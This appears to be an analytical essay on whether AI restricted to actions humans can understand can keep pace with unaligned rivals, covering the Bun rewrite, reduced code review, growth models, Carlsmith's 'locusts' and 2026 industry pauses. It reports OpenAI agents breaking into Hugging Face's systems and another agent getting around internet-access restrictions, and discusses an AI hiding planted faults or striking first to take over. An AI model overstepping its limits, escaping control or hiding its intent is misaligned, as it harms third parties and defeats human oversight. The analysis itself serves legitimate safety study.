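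Most plans for gaining influence can't have a proof of this kind, because Lean needs an exactly stated theorem to check. Nobody has defined what it means for a company to remain under its owner's control as exactly as mathematicians define a prime number. Parts of a plan may still be provable. For example, an AI could prove that a program never reveals a password, provided that someone has correctly described the program and what counts as revealing the password.

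### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Programmers more often rely on tests, which show only that a program behaves correctly in the cases they cover. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a very large project that people accepted mainly on the basis of tests. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig, and mistakes in handling memory caused crashes and leaks. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. He estimated that a small team would need a year, but he did it in 11 days using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

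Sumner began by spending about three hours with Claude on rules for translating Zig into Rust. After a trial on three files, 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448. One copy translated a file, two others reviewed the translation for faults, and another round fixed what they found. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

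The main check was Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks of what the program does. The tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could show whether the new version behaved like the old one. Sumner had to understand the translation rules, the review process and roughly what the tests covered, but not the more than one million lines that the project added.

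Requiring people to understand the code would have taken far longer than 11 days. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A programmer who could review 200 lines an hour would need six and a half hours to review one minute of that output, and 5,000 hours to review a million lines. Ten programmers working at that rate would need about three months to review the million lines. In this case, requiring understanding would mostly have added time and effort, and the final code might have been much the same.

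In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) objects that the tests can't support so much confidence. He asks why tests that had failed to catch many bugs in the old code should be enough for a million lines of new code that no human has reviewed. The question is fair, though Kelley isn't a neutral critic either, since he leads the Zig project and has been in dispute with Sumner.

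Besides being tested, the code was reviewed by copies of Claude. In one file, Claude had written code that released a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, and then released it a second time. The Rust compiler accepted the code, although Sumner had moved to Rust to avoid just this sort of mistake. One of the reviewers found it, but nobody knows how many similar mistakes both the reviewers and the tests missed.

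People began using the rewritten Bun before that question was answered. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files and a version number for Bun that was newer than its latest official release (Willison 2026). He concluded that the rewritten Bun was already running on millions of devices. Wide use will expose common faults quickly, but it is a much weaker test for rare faults, and weaker still for faults that an AI planted to stay hidden until it could use them.

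### When reviewers can't keep up

Bun was an unusual project controlled by one enthusiast. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the software that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

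The company reached its target in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by handing reviews to AI:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
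| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The remaining human reviews also became more superficial. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to final acceptance than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of correction. He and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers spent more effort engaging with the code, not that the code needed more repairs. The comparison can't prove that AI caused the delay, because developers may have used AI for changes that were harder to review anyway.

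These figures give a rough estimate of how much closer human attention would have reduced output. The share of pull requests with review comments fell from 39% to 21% while the total grew 3.1 times, so the number with comments grew about 1.7 times. If the company had kept the share at 39%, and reviewers could not have commented on more pull requests than they did, output could have grown only 1.7 times. A rival without that rule would have made almost twice as many changes. The true loss could be smaller, since reviewers may have had time to spare and the extra changes may have been the least valuable. It could also be larger, because a reviewer can comment on a change without understanding it.

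The company seems to have lost little by reviewing less closely. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. But these measures would miss an undiscovered security hole, or code that works today but that no employee will know how to modify in three years.

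## Does aligned AI have to match unrestricted rivals?

An AI limited to work people can follow may be slower or less effective than a rival without that limit. In Christiano's opening example, humans start with 99 times the resources of the unaligned AI, so they can tolerate losing some of their lead. How much they can tolerate depends on whether the loss happens once or continues.

### A loss that happens once

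Suppose that each unit of human resources gains only a fraction *c* as much influence as a unit of the unaligned AI's, because the humans' own AI has to pass over some good actions. Humans start with 99 units and the unaligned AI with 1. Then:

human share = 99*c* / (99*c* + 1)

If the aligned AI is half as effective as its rival, humans end up with 49.5/50.5, or about 98%, of the influence. If it is a tenth as effective, they still get about 91%. The two sides have equal influence only when the aligned AI is 1/99 as effective as its rival.

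Humans who start with less have much less room. For other starting positions, 99 becomes the ratio of human resources to the AI's:

| Effectiveness of aligned AI (*c*) | Humans start with 99% | Humans start with 90% | Humans start with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 82% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 47% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 8% | 1% |

The middle column shows the hedge fund example from Xu's *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*. If the fund can copy its competitors, it should keep at least 90% of the wealth. If it were only a tenth as effective as they are, it would end up with slightly less than half.

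The starting position therefore matters as much as the handicap. In a comment on Christiano's essay, alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep at least that share. But he wondered how humans would get to 99%. He usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, and he expected unaligned AI to get most of the resources in those cases.

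### A loss that compounds

If both sides reinvest what they gain, the restriction may slow the growth of human resources year after year. Let *d* be the AI's yearly growth rate minus the humans', with both compounding continuously. After *t* years:

human share = 99 / (99 + e^(*dt*))

The shares are equal when e^(*dt*) reaches 99, which gives:

*t* = ln 99 / *d* ≈ 4.6 / *d*

If the AI's resources grow at a rate of 0.10 a year and the humans' at 0.03, *d* is 0.07, and the AI catches up after about 66 years. If *d* is 0.7, it catches up in under seven years.

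| Human share | Years to reach it if *d* = 0.07 | Years to reach it if *d* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 30 | 3 |
| 75% | 50 | 5 |
| 50% | 66 | 6.6 |
| 8% | 100 | 10 |

Humans keep most of their share for a long time and then lose it quickly. The outcome depends on both how long the growth lasts and how unequal it is. If growth stops after 20 years because everything worth having has an owner, a difference of 0.07 leaves humans with 96%, while a difference of 0.7 leaves them with less than 0.01%. To keep 90%, they would need to hold the difference below about 0.12.

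How much an aligned AI loses by being "half as effective" as its rival depends on whether the disadvantage compounds. If its users start with 99% of resources, and it gains half as much influence per unit of resources in a single scramble, they end up with 98% of the influence. If it instead earns 10% a year while its rival earns 20%, and both reinvest everything, the rival catches up in about 53 years.

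A delay need not do much harm. Suppose people need a year to understand each of their AI's ideas, and then use it as well as the rival does. If everyone's resources double each year, humans always have half of what they would have had without the delay. That is the same as *c* = 0.5, so they keep 98% despite always being a year behind. They are in serious trouble only if the delay grows, for instance because each new idea takes longer to teach than the last, or if some good ideas never become understandable.

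### What the formulas leave out

The formulas describe a peaceful contest with steady growth. An AI with 1% of resources would not need to outgrow the other side if it could destroy it. If the AI had even a 1% chance each year of a successful attack, humans would have about a 52% chance of surviving the 66 years it needs to catch up at the slower rate.

A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that copying a rival's strategy can come too late. In the commenter's example, two gunfighters have equally fast reactions, but one waits to copy the other, whose strategy is to shoot first, and is killed. The commenter thought that attack is so much easier than defence with current technology that a hostile group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning. As another reader replied, strategy-stealing doesn't require waiting to see what the opponent does, but this doesn't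 help people who don't know they have an opponent. An AI that hides until it is ready can still strike first.

Decisive technologies could help either side. If such a technology depends mainly on money and factories, the side with 99 times as much of both will probably get it first. But if it depends on an idea no human can follow, a restricted AI might never be able to use it, however rich its users are. The formulas also ignore advantages of scale. A large economy can support more specialists and bigger machines than a small one, which might let the human economy grow faster than the rival AI's despite the restriction.

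### Stopping a rival instead of matching it

Christiano observes in his conclusion that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad without copying it. He suggests, for example, that the majority could tax savings to take back any advantage that savers gain over people who spend. Humans with a large majority would also have this option, which the strategy-stealing argument does not use. In the growth model, a yearly tax of a little under 7% on the AI's resources would cancel a difference of 0.07.

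The majority can also change the rules. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure procedures that happen to favour one set of values. Nobody with other values can copy a strategy that depends on those procedures, but people can replace the parliament with one that treats values more equally, if they have kept the power to do so. Similarly, Shah expected humans to do better than 99% in practice by agreeing to shut down unaligned systems.

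Stopping a rival can take much less ingenuity than matching it. Someone who knows where a data centre is and has the authority to cut its power can close it without understanding the trading strategy that funded it. An AI limited to actions humans can understand might therefore be good enough for enforcement even where it would lose in open competition.

But enforcement requires people to notice the unaligned AI, recognise that its actions are harmful, and agree to act while they still can. A superhuman plan may look like ordinary business until it succeeds, and overseers who can't evaluate it will have trouble justifying a shutdown. They also have limited time. With a growth difference of 0.7, humans still hold 92% after three years, when a shutdown might seem unnecessary, but their share falls to 50% within another four years.

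### Carlsmith's question: can goodness compete?

In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how far people should go to stop rivals. He worries that competition rewards power. If people can gain power by giving up things that make life good, such as leisure, beauty or concern for the weak, those who give up the most may win.

Carlsmith thinks human workers will lose to AI at almost every kind of work, but that human values might still compete. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. AI could replace the guard without replacing the parents' values or the children.

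Carlsmith then separates two reasons why good values might be at a disadvantage. The first is an alignment tax, the extra burden of getting AI to pursue good goals at all, perhaps because they are harder to measure than clicks. The second is the content of the values. Someone who refuses to lie or steal gives up some useful strategies even if her AI does exactly what she wants. Carlsmith argues that this second disadvantage would remain after researchers had solved the technical problem of alignment.

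Limiting AI to actions humans can understand could belong in either category. If people impose the limit only because they have no other way to check what their AI is doing, it is an alignment tax, and better evaluation methods could remove it. But some people may want to understand how their civilisation works for its own sake, and would refuse to live under plans nobody can understand, however trustworthy the AI. Better oversight would not remove the limit for them, because it comes from what they value.

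Carlsmith also distinguishes competition that hurts everybody from competition that favours bad values. A small model from a later forum discussion illustrates the difference. Two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one by burning some of what they have. If one burns *a* and the other burns *b*, the first player ends up with:

(0.5 − *a*) + *a* / (*a* + *b*)

In equilibrium, each burns 0.25, half of its property, and they divide the second galaxy equally, so each ends up with 0.75. If they had agreed to divide it without burning anything, each would have had 1. Both would prefer that agreement, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilisations could find a way to make and enforce it.

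He is more worried about actors he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In the same model, a locust would burn its entire half to get as much of the second galaxy as it could. The other player's best reply is to burn about 0.21, which leaves that player with 0.59 in total and gives the locust 71% of the new galaxy. The locust would not agree to save resources because it has no use for what it would save, unlike a paperclip maximiser, which needs something left over to make into paperclips.

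### Is it possible to constrain the competition, and would it be good?

Carlsmith says the usual answer to locusts is to prevent anyone from creating them or to stop them from becoming dangerous. That might mean limits on settling space, reproduction, technological progress or military power. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

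He isn't sure that such control is possible. Those in charge would have to foresee new threats, survive internal conflicts, and keep their values from drifting while still allowing some change. Selection would also continue inside the system. For example, officials who came to love power for its own sake might rise faster than colleagues who wanted it only to do their jobs, and the institution would slowly become more like what it was guarding against.

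Carlsmith also questions whether more control is desirable. People who argue for it tend to imagine their favourite version, but they might get tyranny, incompetence or stagnation. A competitive future may also be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if any sufficiently intelligent, self-aware mind is conscious, a world of locusts would contain a lot of consciousness. Still, he thinks the chance that unlimited competition would be terrible is high enough that people should not allow it. He concludes that the best futures probably require a lot of constraint, at least on locust-like values.

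An audience member asked whether the failures of strategy-stealing favour bad values, since bad actors may have scruples and weaknesses too. Carlsmith conceded that he was cheating a little, because he could choose the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems. It would be astonishing if no conceivable set of values had an advantage over ours. In practice, only the rivals people actually build matter, and these may not include a locust.

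Another listener pointed to markets, where companies compete by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve those who have money, and that they would work just as smoothly for unconscious machines trading staples and paperclips.

A written comment raised the objection that would change his conclusion most. The commenter thought it about 80% likely that whoever first reaches resources in space can defend them easily, since attackers would have to send forces across enormous distances. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Someone else replied that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, so defenders might have to do without them.

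Users of restricted AI on Earth could also grow more slowly than a rival and still keep what they had, if a small part of their resources were enough to protect the rest. They would miss out only on unclaimed resources. But the same commenter gave about a 40% chance that a civilisation could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space itself that would destroy everything it reached. No local defence would work against that, so people would have to prevent it everywhere.

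### Is the assumption mostly false?

Several readers of Christiano's essay accepted his list of eleven possible failures but rejected his conclusion that the strategy-stealing assumption is mostly true. In LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2019, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the essay as even-handed but found it strange that Christiano reached that conclusion. The essay had persuaded him that the assumption was mostly false, because he thought an unaligned AI would have enough tactical advantages to "punch above its weight" even in nearly ideal conditions. After the events of 2020, he doubted that conditions would be anywhere near ideal.

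A commenter on *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* went further and would have ended Christiano's essay by calling the assumption "more-or-less totally false" and a waste of time. The commenter repeated Christiano's point about human fragility and added that humans would be quarrelling among themselves and obeying laws that an unaligned AI ignored. The commenter also listed the handicap discussed here, that people may make AI safe by making it less powerful, for example by having it act cautiously and wait for human approval.

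The poll attached to Christiano's essay suggests that these critics were not unusual. Readers estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Mowshowitz answered 17%, the median of the 23 answers was 28%, and only four people gave more than 50%. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll measures opinion only among interested forum members.

The defenders mostly make a more modest claim. Hubinger nominated the essay for the review because he thought the ways the assumption fails help clarify the problems people need to solve. In the later forum discussion, one participant said that people who bring up strategy-stealing usually want to know why it fails in a particular case and how much that matters. *Disentangling Perspectives* says that the assumption is basically impossible to make true in practice, but that the framework is still useful. It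 notes that success often depends on controlling one resource for which a good policy is easy to work out, so nobody needs to steal a strategy. In such a contest, limiting an AI to actions humans can understand would put it at very little disadvantage.

Both sides can be right about different cases. If the tactical advantages Mowshowitz describes work like a one-time loss for humans, they may not be decisive against a rival that starts with 1% of resources, since humans could be ten times less effective and still keep 91%. But the strategy-stealing assumption is not safe to rely on when the two sides start level, or when one side's advantage grows every year. The possibility of a surprise attack is a stronger reason for pessimism than any of the smaller handicaps, because it could defeat humans who were ahead on every other measure.

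### Restraint by one company

The case for matching unrestricted rivals assumes that people under competitive pressure will refuse limits that put them at a disadvantage, or lose if they accept them. In 2026, AI companies gave some evidence about whether people will refuse such limits.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

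This is what we would expect from the growth model, since a company far ahead can pause and stay in front, while one level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it pauses. It also shows how a safety rule can depend on an advantage that competition tends to remove. A developer might likewise limit its AI to actions humans can understand while it was comfortably ahead, then drop the limit when a rival came close.

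More pauses followed within months of the change, which the publication Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it paused more of its work after another agent got around restrictions on internet access. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to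 do.

So competitive pressure does not always stop a developer from slowing down. OpenAI accepted real delays while its competitors kept working, but it did so after its systems had caused harm or misbehaved in tests, when carrying on could have hurt the company itself. The pauses were also temporary, so they set the company back much less than a permanent restriction would. For an actor whose resources grow at a rate of 0.7 a year, two weeks without growth mean a one-time loss of less than 3%. A developer that limited its AI to actions humans can understand would be at a disadvantage for as long as the limit lasted, and would have to accept that before anything had gone wrong.

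### Restraint by agreement

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026).

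Evaluators are a relatively small burden on a company, while slowing down alone could make it lose its position. Amodei's plan therefore has each company take the easier step by itself, and has companies and countries take the harder ones together, much as one would expect from the strategy-stealing argument. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). The release shows how little a call for joint restraint changes until others have agreed to terms. It doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since he had not promised to slow down alone.

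Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026). On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026).

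An effective agreement would change the arithmetic. If a rule makes everyone's AI less effective by the same factor *c*, the factor cancels:

99*c* / (99*c* + *c*) = 99%

Humans could then accept even a severe limit to understandable actions, because every rival would be under the same limit. But an unaligned AI that had escaped its developers' control would not follow such a rule, and neither would a developer who cheated in secret. The original formula applies again against these rivals. If the rule made aligned AI a tenth as effective, and evaders held 1% of resources, the people who obeyed would end up with 91% of resources in a peaceful contest decided by a one-time loss. If the evaders also grew faster, the agreement would have to include a way to find them and shut them down within a few years.
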